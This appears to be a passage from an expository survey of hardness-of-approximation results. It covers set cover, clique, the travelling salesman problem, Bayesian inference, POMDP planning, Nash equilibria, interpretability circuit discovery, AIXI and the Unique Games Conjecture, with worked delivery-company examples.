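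Researchers took longer to show that no fast algorithm does noticeably better. According to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021), Raz's theorem on parallel repetition, combined with earlier work, ruled out factors below a quarter of log n. Uriel Feige then ruled out (1 − ε) ln n for every ε > 0, but he assumed that some NP problems need more than quasi-polynomial time (n to the power of some power of log n), which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proved that approximation within the same factor is NP-hard, so the limit of ln n now holds if P ≠ NP.

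The logarithmic factor applies to set cover when the sets are unrestricted. Either of two restrictions moves the problem up to the constant grade. If no depot can serve more than 50 addresses, the greedy algorithm has a factor of at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5, however many addresses there are. If no address is within reach of more than three depots, another simple algorithm has a factor of 3.

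### Clique and colouring

No constant can be the threshold for clique, because a fast algorithm with any constant factor above 1 can be used to build one with a smaller factor. Suppose a fast algorithm had factor 100. If the largest clique in a network has k points, the network of pairs described earlier has a clique of k² points, and the algorithm finds one with at least k²/100 points. These points have at least k/10 different entries in either the first or the second position, and those entries form a clique in the original network. This improves the factor from 100 to 10. Repeating the step reduces it to about 3.2, and further repetitions bring it as close to 1 as we like. Since the PCP theorem excludes some constant factor above 1, it excludes every constant factor.

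The limit for clique is far worse than any constant factor. Zuckerman (2007), in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number*, proved that for every ε > 0 it is NP-hard to approximate the largest clique within a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the number of points. The same holds for graph colouring, where the aim is to give linked points different colours using as few colours as possible. In exam timetabling, for example, the points are exams, a link means that some student takes both, and the colours are time slots. Returning a single point approximates clique within a factor of n, and giving every exam its own slot does the same for colouring, so Zuckerman's result leaves little room for a better guarantee.

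Håstad had proved the bound for clique earlier, but his reduction used random choices, so he had to assume that NP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve without error in polynomial time on average. Assuming only P ≠ NP, he could exclude a factor of just n^(1/2−ε). He needed the random choices to keep the network small. Twenty rounds of plain repetition produced 9.2 × 10⁹⁴ points and a factor of only about 14, a tiny power of the number of points. A suitable random sample of the repeated sequences gives a much smaller network in which the gap is still wide. Zuckerman showed how to choose the sample without random bits, using walks on expanders and results from additive number theory.

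The best known algorithm for clique, Feige's, has a weak guarantee. *On the Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) describes how it returns a single point if the largest clique has fewer than n/(log n)³ points. Among a million people, with logarithms to base 2, the algorithm may name one person and still meet its guarantee when the largest group who all know each other has 126 members.

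The theorem applies to networks of growing size, so it does not establish what a fast program can guarantee at one fixed size, such as 10,000 points (a graph with 10,000 vertices). With ε = 0.1, the formula for the excluded factor gives 10,000 to the power 0.9, or about 3,981, at that size. If the largest clique had 3,981 members, an algorithm with that factor could return just one of them.

A simple program can beat a factor of n^0.9 on a network of 10,000 points by checking all 1.7 × 10¹¹ groups of three. If it finds three points that are all linked, its factor is at most 10,000/3, or about 3,333, because no clique has more than 10,000 points. If it finds none, the largest clique has at most two points, so any linked pair is a best answer. Checking groups of three beats n^0.9 in every network with fewer than 59,049 points, and checking groups of four does so in every network with fewer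 than 1,048,576.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for any fixed group size, n^0.9 becomes the smaller factor once n is large enough. The theorem covers only algorithms that must keep their guarantee for every n, so it doesn't support the figure of 3,981 at 10,000 points or rule out a fast program that finds the largest clique in every network of that size.

### Travelling salesman with arbitrary distances

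The cost of a journey sometimes has no relation to geography. A direct flight, for example, can cost far more than the same journey with a stop. If the costs in the travelling salesman problem can be any numbers, no useful approximation is possible. Sahni and Gonzalez proved this in *P-Complete Approximation Problems* in 1976, long before the PCP theorem, and their proof is short enough to give in full.

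As before, making missing roads very long widens the gap in the road-map reduction. The NP-complete road question asks for a Hamiltonian cycle, a trip that goes through every town once and uses only roads. Suppose a fast algorithm always finds a tour at most 10 times as long as the shortest. Our example map has five towns, A to E, with roads A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A and B–D. Following a lecture page from Washington State University, we give every road length 1 and every missing road length 10 × 5 + 1 = 51.

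The tour A–B–C–D–E–A uses only roads and has length 5, so the algorithm must return a tour no longer than 50. Every other tour uses at least one missing road and has length at least 51 + 4 = 55. The algorithm therefore has to return the Hamiltonian cycle.

If we delete the road E–A, town A has only one road left, so no Hamiltonian cycle exists and the shortest tour has length 55. Any tour the algorithm returns is then longer than 50. We can therefore tell whether the map has a Hamiltonian cycle by comparing the length of the returned tour with 50.

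The same argument works for n towns and any factor r, with each missing road given length rn + 1. If there is a Hamiltonian cycle, the shortest tour has length n, and the algorithm returns one of length at most rn. If there isn't, every tour uses a missing road and has length at least (rn + 1) + (n − 1) = rn + n, which is more than rn. A fast algorithm with factor r would therefore decide an NP-complete problem quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

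The proof does not require r to be constant. It still works with r = 2ⁿ, because the number n × 2ⁿ + 1 takes little more than n binary digits to write down, so the translation stays fast. If zero distances are allowed, roads can have length 0 and missing roads length 1. Trevisan observes that it is then NP-hard even to tell whether the shortest tour has length zero, so guaranteeing any approximation factor is also NP-hard.

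Local search starts with some tour and makes small changes until none would shorten it. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved that, unless P = NP, a local search whose steps each take polynomial time can stop at a tour arbitrarily longer than the best one when the distances between cities are unrestricted. Helsgaun found the optimal Swedish tour by a kind of local search, but his distances came from a real map.

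### How small changes move a problem

The impossibility proof relies on two rules that a delivery company rarely faces: a missing road counts as 51 even if a short detour exists, and the van may not pass through a town twice. On the second map, a van that may revisit towns can drive A–B–C–D–E and return to A through D and B, for a total of 7 instead of 55.

The travelling salesman problem becomes easier to approximate if the tour may visit a city more than once. Trevisan points out that allowing repeat visits turns the general problem into the metric one, in which no direct leg is longer than a detour. The metric problem can be approximated within a constant factor, although nobody knows the best constant. There is an approximation scheme if the distances are straight-line distances in the plane or shortest routes on a planar network, meaning a map whose roads can be drawn without crossings.

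Arora's scheme extends to points in any fixed number of dimensions, but its running time is doubly exponential in that number. Trevisan proved that if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to log n, no approximation scheme exists unless P = NP.

Two problems can be equivalent to solve exactly but differ in how well they can be approximated. An independent set is a set of points with no links between them, such as people who have no quarrels with each other. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link. The points outside an independent set always form a vertex cover, and the points outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, so finding the largest independent set exactly is the same task as finding the smallest vertex cover.

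The smallest cover is easy to approximate. An algorithm can pick any link with neither end chosen, choose both ends, and repeat until every link has a chosen end. The picked links share no points, and any cover must contain at least one end of each, so this cover is at most twice the size of the smallest. Whether a fast algorithm can achieve a constant factor below 2 is an open question. Independent set is the clique problem with links and non-links exchanged, so it has the same limit of n^(1−ε).

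The guarantee for the cover does not carry over to the independent set. Suppose that, of 10,000 points, the smallest cover has 4,900 and the largest independent set has 5,100. An algorithm with factor 2 may return a cover of 9,800 points. The 200 points outside it form an independent set, but the largest one is more than 25 times that size. If the smallest cover has 5,000 points, the algorithm may return all 10,000 and leave none. Mouatadid warns more generally, in *Some Inapproximability Results*, that some reductions do not preserve approximations.

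Independent set is easier to approximate when each person quarrels with few others. If nobody quarrels with more than nine people, we can repeatedly pick someone and remove that person's opponents. Each pick uses up at most ten people, so among 10,000 people this yields at least 1,000, which is within a factor of 10 of the best. Colouring is also easier when the network is guaranteed to need at most three colours. A fast algorithm by Avrim Blum and David Karger colours any such network with n^(3/14) colours, up to logarithmic factors, far fewer than the general limit would suggest.

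### A case above NP

The solutions to all these problems are short enough to write down and check, but this isn't true when a task asks for a long sequence of changes. Suppose a hospital has two valid staff rotas and wants to turn one into the other by changing one entry at a time. Some rules may break on the way, and the hospital wants as few as possible broken at any one time.

*Optimal PSPACE-hardness of Approximating q-CSP Reconfiguration* (Hirahara and Ohsaka, 2026) studies the general form of this task. The input is a set of constraints, each on q variables, and two assignments that satisfy all of them. A solution is a sequence of assignments from the first to the second that changes one variable at a time. Its score is the smallest fraction of constraints satisfied at any step. Deciding whether a sequence with score 1 exists is PSPACE-complete once q and the number of values each variable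 can take are large enough. Such a sequence may have exponentially many steps, so it doesn't provide short evidence for a yes answer.

Hirahara and Ohsaka proved that, for constraints on q variables, approximating the best score within a ratio of 1/2^(q−1) + ε is PSPACE-hard, even when a sequence with score 1 exists. This ratio is just above 0.5 for two variables, 0.25 for three and 0.125 for four. The best earlier PSPACE-hardness result for two variables covered only ratios of 0.9 and above, which left open whether achieving a ratio of 0.51 might require only the power of NP.

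Changing the variables in a random order explains these numbers. Halfway through, each variable that has to change still has its old value with probability 1/2. A constraint certainly holds if its variables all have their old values or all have their new ones, because both assignments satisfy it. If q of its variables change, the probability of this is 2 × (1/2)^q, or 1/2^(q−1), and it is higher at other moments. If no variable occurs in too many constraints, some order keeps the score from falling much below this value.

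At most O(log n) variables can occur in a large share of the constraints, so these variables have only polynomially many combinations of values. Hirahara and Ohsaka use this to shorten any perfect sequence to one of polynomial length that scores at least 1/2^(q−1) − ε. The shortened sequence can be checked in polynomial time, so the gap problem is in NP below the threshold. With two variables per constraint, an existing algorithm solves it in polynomial time. With four or more it is NP-complete, and with three its status is open. If every variable occurs in the same number of constraints, a fast algorithm finds a good sequence for every q. Accepting a lower score can therefore change a problem from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, which is still hard.

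PSPACE-hardness also rests on a weaker assumption, because even if P equalled NP, no polynomial-time algorithm could beat the threshold as long as P and PSPACE differ. However, the theorem requires variables with many possible values, and the number of values grows as ε shrinks, so it does not establish the same threshold for true-or-false variables.

### Which variant the task needs

The names "travelling salesman problem" and "graph colouring" each cover variants that differ in how well they can be approximated. Checking a claimed limit therefore requires identifying the exact variant that its theorem covers, including any restrictions on distances, sets or links, and looking up how well that variant can be approximated. It also requires checking whether the real task needs that variant.

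Assigning rooms to lectures is a colouring problem in which the lectures are points, links join lectures that overlap, and the rooms are colours. The limit of n^(1−ε) doesn't apply if the times are fixed. Taking the lectures in order of starting time, and opening a new room only when all the others are occupied, uses as few rooms as possible. If this method opens a twelfth room, twelve lectures are under way at that moment, so any assignment needs at least twelve rooms.

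Exam timetabling leads to the general problem because any network can arise from it. For every link, we can imagine a student who takes the two exams it joins. The limit therefore applies to a program that must handle every possible list of enrolments, but a university only needs a timetable for the lists its students produce.

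## Approximation limits for inference, planning and games

The delivery company also has to judge from a few signs whether a van's engine is worn, decide when to repair it, and set prices against competitors. Any intelligent agent likewise has to draw conclusions from evidence, plan with incomplete information and deal with other agents. Theorists have proved that approximation is hard for the standard formal version of each task. They have also found kinds of structure, many common in real tasks, that make approximation easier.

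### Inference in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from causes to effects. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. In the company's network, arrows might run from mileage to engine wear and from wear to a warning light. Inference means computing the probability of one quantity given observed values of others, such as the probability that the engine is worn when the light is on.

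Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This is because a network can encode a SAT formula, as Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013). Each variable becomes a fair coin toss, and each clause becomes a node that is true exactly when the tosses satisfy the clause. A final node Y is true exactly when all the clause nodes are, so the probability that Y is true equals the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. With 50 variables, this probability is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ if one assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if none does.

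Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard for two kinds of error. A relative approximation must lie within a factor of 1 + ε of the true probability. The encoding above already shows that finding one is NP-hard, because the estimate must be 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and positive if it is satisfiable.

An absolute approximation, which may differ from the true probability by up to ε, is easier when we aren't conditioning on evidence. We can simulate the network 10,000 times, and the fraction of runs in which Y is true will usually be within 0.01 of the true probability. This stops working when we condition on a rare event. If Y is true in one run in 10¹⁵, we will almost never see a run that matches the evidence "Y is true".

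The hardness proof uses such evidence. Suppose a fast algorithm estimates every conditional probability with an error below 0.5. We ask it how likely the first variable is to be true, given that Y is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability is above 0, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. Otherwise the real probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment makes it false. We fix the variable accordingly, add its value to the evidence and repeat for the next variable. After 50 questions we have a complete assignment, which satisfies the formula if any assignment does. The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, from Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, gives the same threshold of 0.5. Always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than this constant guess.

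The difficulty remains even for simple formulas. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting satisfying assignments, whose number determines the probability of Y, is intractable even for formulas without negation. Finding one satisfying assignment of such a formula is trivial, since we can set every variable to true. Roth also proved that even estimating the number is intractable for most of the restricted classes he considered.

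Even a rough count of a formula's satisfying assignments is hard to compute, because it can reveal the size of the largest independent set in a network, which is NP-hard to find in general. An independent set is a set of points with no links between them. We treat each point as a true-or-false variable and, for every link, write a clause saying that at least one of its ends is true. The false points in each satisfying assignment then form an independent set, and every independent set arises from exactly one assignment. Suppose the network has ten points. We replace each by 20 copies, and link all copies of two points if the originals were linked. Each independent set of s original points becomes about 10⁶ˢ sets, because we can use any non-empty selection of each point's copies. Ten points have at most 1,024 independent sets, so the largest ones dominate the total, and an estimate that is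 wrong by a factor of ten still reveals their size.

Inference becomes tractable when the network is close to a tree. Treewidth measures how far the network is from a tree, and standard methods use tables that grow exponentially with the treewidth but not with the number of quantities. For example, an engine that is good or bad on each of 1,000 days has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories. If each day's condition depends only on the previous day's, a program can get the exact probabilities by updating two numbers 1,000 times.

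Noise can also make approximation easier. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) point out that the hardness result is about networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. For other networks, they give a randomised algorithm that achieves a good relative approximation in polynomial time. Huggins describes the condition in terms of the largest and smallest probability that a value can have as its causes vary. The ratio between the two must not grow faster than a polynomial in the network's size. A light that comes on for 90% of worn engines and 10% of good ones has a ratio of 9. In the SAT network, a clause is certainly true or certainly false, so the ratio is infinite.

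The number of observations must also stay small, because many weak observations can have the same effect as one that is certain. Suppose a formula has 50 variables and each clause has 50 independent detectors, each right 90% of the time, which all report that the clause holds. An assignment that violates a clause is then at least 9⁵⁰ times less likely than a satisfying one. This factor is much larger than the number of possible assignments, 2⁵⁰, so the evidence again picks out the satisfying ones.

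### Planning with a hidden state

Planning also involves choosing actions. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the planner sees the state of the world at each step and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The planner tries to collect as much reward as possible. Working backwards from the last step solves this problem in polynomial time when the states are listed explicitly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner sees only a sign of the state, as the company sees the warning light but not the engine. The best action may now depend on everything observed so far, and with ten possible readings a day, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences in a 30-day month.

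Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal plan over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that when rewards are between 0 and 1, the 1987 reduction rules out only approximations with exponentially small error.

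Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, ruled out approximation within any constant factor. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1% of the best possible reward for policies based on the current observation alone, or on the observation and the time. For policies that use the whole history, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best reward within any constant factor, under the weaker assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. Finding a policy based on the current observation that is at least as good as the average such policy is also hard.

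A small game shows where the hardness comes from. There are eight possible clauses on three variables x, y and z, such as "x or y or not z", and each setting of the variables violates exactly one of them. The environment secretly picks one of the eight at random. The agent sets x, y and z in turn and earns 1 if the clause holds. If the agent can't see the clause, its best option is to choose one setting in advance, which wins with probability 7/8. If it can see the clause, it sets x to the value that satisfies the clause and always wins.

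The same game can be built from any 3-SAT formula. An agent that sees nothing must find a single assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, so planning well means solving MAX-3SAT. If the agent sees the clause, it doesn't need to search, however large the formula is.

Lusena and colleagues widen the gap by having the agent play m² rounds, where m is the number of clauses, and rewarding it only if it wins them all. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent always wins by repeating a satisfying assignment. With our eight clauses, it wins all 64 rounds with probability (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. Repetition works here, as it did for cliques, because a plan may have as many steps as the reduction needs.

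Planning remains hard to approximate even with full observation if the description of the problem is compressed. A description using n yes-or-no features can represent 2ⁿ states. Lusena and colleagues proved that coming within a fixed amount of the best reward is EXP-hard for such problems, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, whether or not P = NP. Their construction uses rewards so large that writing one out takes exponentially many digits, and few real tasks have such rewards.

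### Informative observations

In the game, the hardness disappears when the agent sees the clause. Golowich and colleagues asked how much an agent has to see for this to happen in general. They call a POMDP γ-observable if any two probability distributions over the hidden states lead to distributions over observations that differ by at least γ times as much as the original two. The difference between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2.

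For such problems they found an algorithm whose expected reward is within ε of the best. With S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, it takes time H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴), where C is a constant. This is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically with SH/ε.

The algorithm works because old information soon stops mattering. Suppose two planners receive the same observations but start with different beliefs about the state, one correct and one spread evenly over all states. After t steps, the expected difference between their beliefs is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ, so a planner can ignore all but the most recent observations. The guarantee is far from practical. With 1,000 states and γ = 1/2, the bound takes 179 steps to fall below 0.01. With two actions and ten observations, there are 20¹⁷⁹ histories of that length.

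Under ETH, no algorithm can do much better in general. Golowich and colleagues use the clause game again, with occasional true readings. An agent now fails only if its readings mislead it throughout a round, which rarely happens. For a formula with n variables, the reduction therefore needs roughly 2 to the power √n rounds to create a gap, so the planning problem has a size K of about that order. Since log K is about √n, 2ⁿ steps is about K to the power log K. If ETH is false, this argument gives no lower bound. Assuming P ≠ NP instead would not be enough, because the reduction takes more than polynomial time.

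Some conditions that sound just as reasonable are too weak, such as requiring only that any two individual states produce clearly different observations. Golowich and colleagues give each clause two hidden states whose observations cancel out. Each state has a distinct pattern of observations, but an agent that considers both states of a clause equally likely learns nothing about which clause it faces. Planning is then as hard as it is with no observations. This reduction does run in polynomial time, so planning with an error below 1/m, where m is the number of clauses, remains NP-hard even if ETH is false.

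In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (November 2026) give a condition that is easier to check. They call a problem ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. They prove that near-optimal planning takes quasi-polynomial time for any fixed ρ. If ρ is 0.2, at least one of the last 31 guesses is right with probability 99.9%. Instead of keeping the full history, the planner can track the probability that each of these guesses is the latest correct one.

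Every problem with a fixed level of observability is also decodable at some fixed level, but the converse is not true. Dobson and colleagues also prove that finding the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard, whereas a linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time. The paired states fail this test, since 1,000 clauses give 2,000 such states and no rule can guess every one correctly more than 0.1% of the time.

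### Equilibria in games

When several agents plan at once, the best plan for one depends on the others. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. But *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) notes that deciding whether there is an equilibrium with some further property, such as one in which a player uses a certain action, is NP-hard even with two players.

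Theorists use a class called PPAD to describe the difficulty of finding any equilibrium. Its standard problem, End-of-Line, has a network of 2ⁿ points arranged in separate lines and loops. A short program computes the points before and after any given point, if they exist. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist, but following the line to reach it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line reduces to it. P ≠ NP does not imply that such problems are hard, so PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

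In a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that finding one in a two-player game with n actions each is PPAD-hard when ε shrinks as one over a polynomial in n. An earlier algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta is much faster when ε is constant. If we sample about log n/ε² actions from each player's equilibrium strategy, playing the sampled actions equally often is nearly as good as playing the full strategy. The algorithm tries all such samples, which takes about n to the power log n/ε² steps. For 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, the exponent is about 690 before constant factors.

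Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε this is close to the best possible. He used PCP techniques and assumed an analogue of ETH for PPAD, which states that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time. Roughgarden, in his lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), says it is far from clear whether this assumption holds. The recent results on 3-SAT could also undermine it, since we can express an End-of-Line instance as a formula of similar size, and a sufficiently fast subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore refute the assumption.

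*Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that finding an equilibrium remains PPAD-complete, under randomised reductions, even when every payoff receives a random change of constant size. Structure in the payoffs can make the problem easier. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. A fast approximation scheme also exists when the sum of the two payoff tables has constant rank, meaning that a fixed number of simple patterns generate it.

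A company that sets prices may not need to find an equilibrium. If it can estimate how often its competitor charges each price, it only has to compute the expected profit from each of its own prices and pick the price with the highest.

### Circuits inside neural networks

Researchers who want to understand a trained neural network often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. This task is closer to inspecting an agent than to the work an agent does. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) formalise many versions of the task for simple layered networks. They find that many are intractable and that additive, multiplicative and probabilistic approximation also fail. In an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023)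 announced a proof that such a task is inapproximable.

For example, a network can compute whether its input satisfies a 3-SAT formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0, and a circuit with no internal units reproduces it. If the formula is satisfiable, the circuit needs at least one internal unit. An algorithm that came within any constant factor of the smallest size would return size 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so it would solve 3-SAT. This argument applies only when the circuit must be right on every possible input. Testing a circuit only on a sample of inputs is a different problem, though Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness for some versions of it too.

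A related problem is to explain a single decision by finding the smallest set of input features that fixes the network's answer. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that approximating the size of this set within a factor of n^(1/2−ε), where n is the number of features, is NP-hard. If the answer must hold for every change to the remaining features within a given range, the problem is hard for a class above NP.

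These limits apply only when we want the smallest circuit or explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives methods with guarantees for weaker goals, such as a circuit from which no single component can be removed. To find one, we can delete each component in turn and put it back if its removal changes the behaviour. For 1,000 components this takes about 1,000 tests per pass, though each test can be hard if it must cover every input. The result may be much larger than the smallest circuit, but it is often small enough to study.

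### Ideals that no computer can reach

Some formal ideals of intelligence can't be computed, however fast the computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no program can compute it for every string. A program can approach it from above by running more and more candidate programs and keeping the shortest one found that prints the string. The estimates eventually reach the true value, but there is no general way to tell when they have.

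An approximation with a guaranteed factor is impossible too. Suppose an estimator were always right to within a factor of 2. We could write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with an estimate above 1,000,000 bits. The true complexity of this string would be at least 500,000 bits. But our program prints it and might be only 10,000 bits long, which is a contradiction. (If the estimator itself is very long, we choose a higher threshold.)

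AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, builds on the same idea. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no algorithm produces a sequence of answers that eventually settles on the right one. If two actions are equally good, an algorithm that keeps refining its estimates may switch between them forever. A version that accepts any action within ε of the best is limit computable, because small differences no longer matter. It is still uncomputable, so no algorithm can guarantee an answer within ε by a known time. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that some versions of Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction,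 are limit computable and others are not.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, when planning has no time limit, no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. No algorithm can always approximate the best average reward over an infinite future either. Lusena and colleagues describe how to translate any computer program into a planning problem whose best average reward is close to 1 if the program eventually stops and close to 0 if it runs forever. Approximating that reward would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

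This does not carry over to rewards that lose value with time. If each day's reward counts 1% less than the previous day's and none exceeds 1, everything after day 1,000 adds less than 0.005 to a total that can reach 100. Planning only the first 1,000 days therefore gives a computable approximation, though the computation may be slow. Only the exact comparison with a threshold remains undecidable.

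### What the formal problem leaves out

Anyone who applies one of these theorems to a real task should list the structure that the task has and the formal problem leaves out. For example, the PSPACE-hardness of POMDP planning does not show that no AI can schedule engine repairs well. The theorem allows the number of hidden states to grow without limit, but a company might need to distinguish only three levels of wear. Its belief about an engine then consists of three percentages that add up to 100, and there are only 5,151 ways to choose them as whole numbers. A program can work backwards through a year of daily decisions with a table of about 1.9 million entries, and use a finer grid if rounding errors matter.

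A larger fleet may have too many states for such a table, and the company would then have to look for other structure. It can test whether readings from the vans identify their condition often enough, whether a fault in one van affects the others, and how far ahead it needs to plan. Each property has to match the condition in a theorem, because planning can stay hard even when sensors can tell any two states apart, as the paired clauses showed.

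Other agents can also remove structure from a problem. A driver who steals fuel, for example, may falsify the readings so that the theft looks like engine wear, whereas nobody designs the symptoms of real wear to mislead the mechanic. A planner that must tell theft from wear can't simply assume that the observations are informative.

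## Where approximation limits are weak, missing or conjectural

The best guarantee for the metric travelling salesman problem has hardly changed since 1976, when an algorithm achieved a factor of 1.5. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved the factor in 2020, but only by about 10⁻³⁶. In 2025, Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta proved that achieving a factor below 111/110 is NP-hard, raising the limit from 117/116. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to find a better gadget (the small piece of network into which a reduction translates a constraint).

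If the shortest tour is 1,000 km, a fast algorithm can guarantee slightly less than 1,500 km, while the hardness theorem rules out only guarantees below about 1,009 km. Neither result covers the range in between.

Several other well-studied problems have such a gap. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. MAX-3-CUT is the same problem with three groups. The entries in the last column of the table depend on a further assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture (UGC).

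| Problem | Best fast algorithm | Ruled out if P ≠ NP | Ruled out if the UGC also holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-CUT | 0.878 | above 16/17, or 0.941 | above 0.878 |
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.836 | above 27/29, or 0.931 | above 0.836 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | below √2, or 1.414 | below 2 |
| Vertex cover, three points per link | 3 | below 1 + √2, or 2.414 | below 3 |
| Vertex cover, k ≥ 4 points per link | k | below k | below k |
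| Colouring a 3-colourable network | about n^0.2 colours | any fixed number of colours | no stronger limit known |
| Metric travelling salesman | just under 1.5 | below 111/110, or 1.009 | no stronger limit known |

Better gadgets alone won't close these gaps. *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026) lowered the limit for MAX-3-CUT from 16/17 to 27/29 in November. It also proves that no other gadget of the same kind can lower it further, so narrowing the remaining range, between 0.836 and 0.931, will take other methods.

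### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), he wanted to know whether a fast algorithm can colour a network when it may use many more colours than necessary. This led him to a problem about rules that each link two variables, so that the value of either one allows exactly one value for the other.

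Suppose three vans, A, B and C, each leave once a week. B must leave two days after A, C three days after B, and A one day after C. If A leaves on Monday, B must leave on Wednesday and C on Saturday, but the last rule then requires A to leave on Sunday. The delays add up to six days instead of seven, so any timetable breaks at least one rule. The value of this unique game, the largest fraction of rules that one timetable can satisfy, is 2/3.

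We can easily check whether all the rules can hold, even with thousands of vans. We choose a day for one van, and the rules then determine the day of every van connected to it. If this leads to a contradiction, we try another day. Each connected group needs at most seven attempts. The method fails if 1% of the rules are wrong, because a chain of 500 randomly chosen rules then avoids all the wrong ones less than 1% of the time.

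The UGC states that for every ε > 0 there is a number of labels r for which it is NP-hard to tell unique games with value at least 1 − ε from those with value at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the task is to distinguish games in which at least 99% of the rules can hold from games in which at most 1% can. As in label cover generally, this requires at least 1/ε labels. The labels here are the days, so the cycle would need at least 100 days instead of seven.

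### How the conjecture fixes the ratio for MAX-CUT

Michel Goemans and David Williamson's 1995 algorithm for MAX-CUT first gives every point a direction in space, so that linked points face opposite ways as far as possible. A link whose ends differ by an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 for opposite directions and 0 for equal ones. Semidefinite programming efficiently finds directions whose total score is within a tiny error of the maximum. That maximum is at least the size of the largest cut, because giving the two sides of any cut opposite directions produces a score equal to the cut's size.

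The algorithm then slices space through the centre at random and puts the points on either side into different groups. The slice separates two directions at angle θ with probability θ/180°. At the worst angle, about 133.6°, a link scores 0.845 but is cut with probability only 0.742, which is 0.878 times its score. On average, the algorithm therefore cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best cut.

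In *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT*, Heilman (2026) describes how Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell matched this ratio. In outline, their reduction replaces each variable of a unique game with a group of points, one for every string of r bits (the positions of the long code). Each rule matches the labels of two variables one to one, so it also matches the bit positions of their strings. The reduction links strings that differ in about 84.5% of the matched positions. If some labelling satisfies nearly all the rules, dividing the strings into two sides by the bit at their variable's label cuts about 84.5% of the links.

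If every labelling breaks almost all the rules, sorting by single bits fails because the chosen positions rarely match. Sorting each string by the majority of its bits still partly works, because when each bit of a long string flips with probability 0.845, the majority changes with probability 0.742. The Majority Is Stablest theorem implies that no cut can do noticeably better in this case. The values for the two cases, 0.845 and 0.742, are therefore the same as those at the algorithm's worst angle, and an algorithm with a ratio above 0.878 could tell the cases apart.

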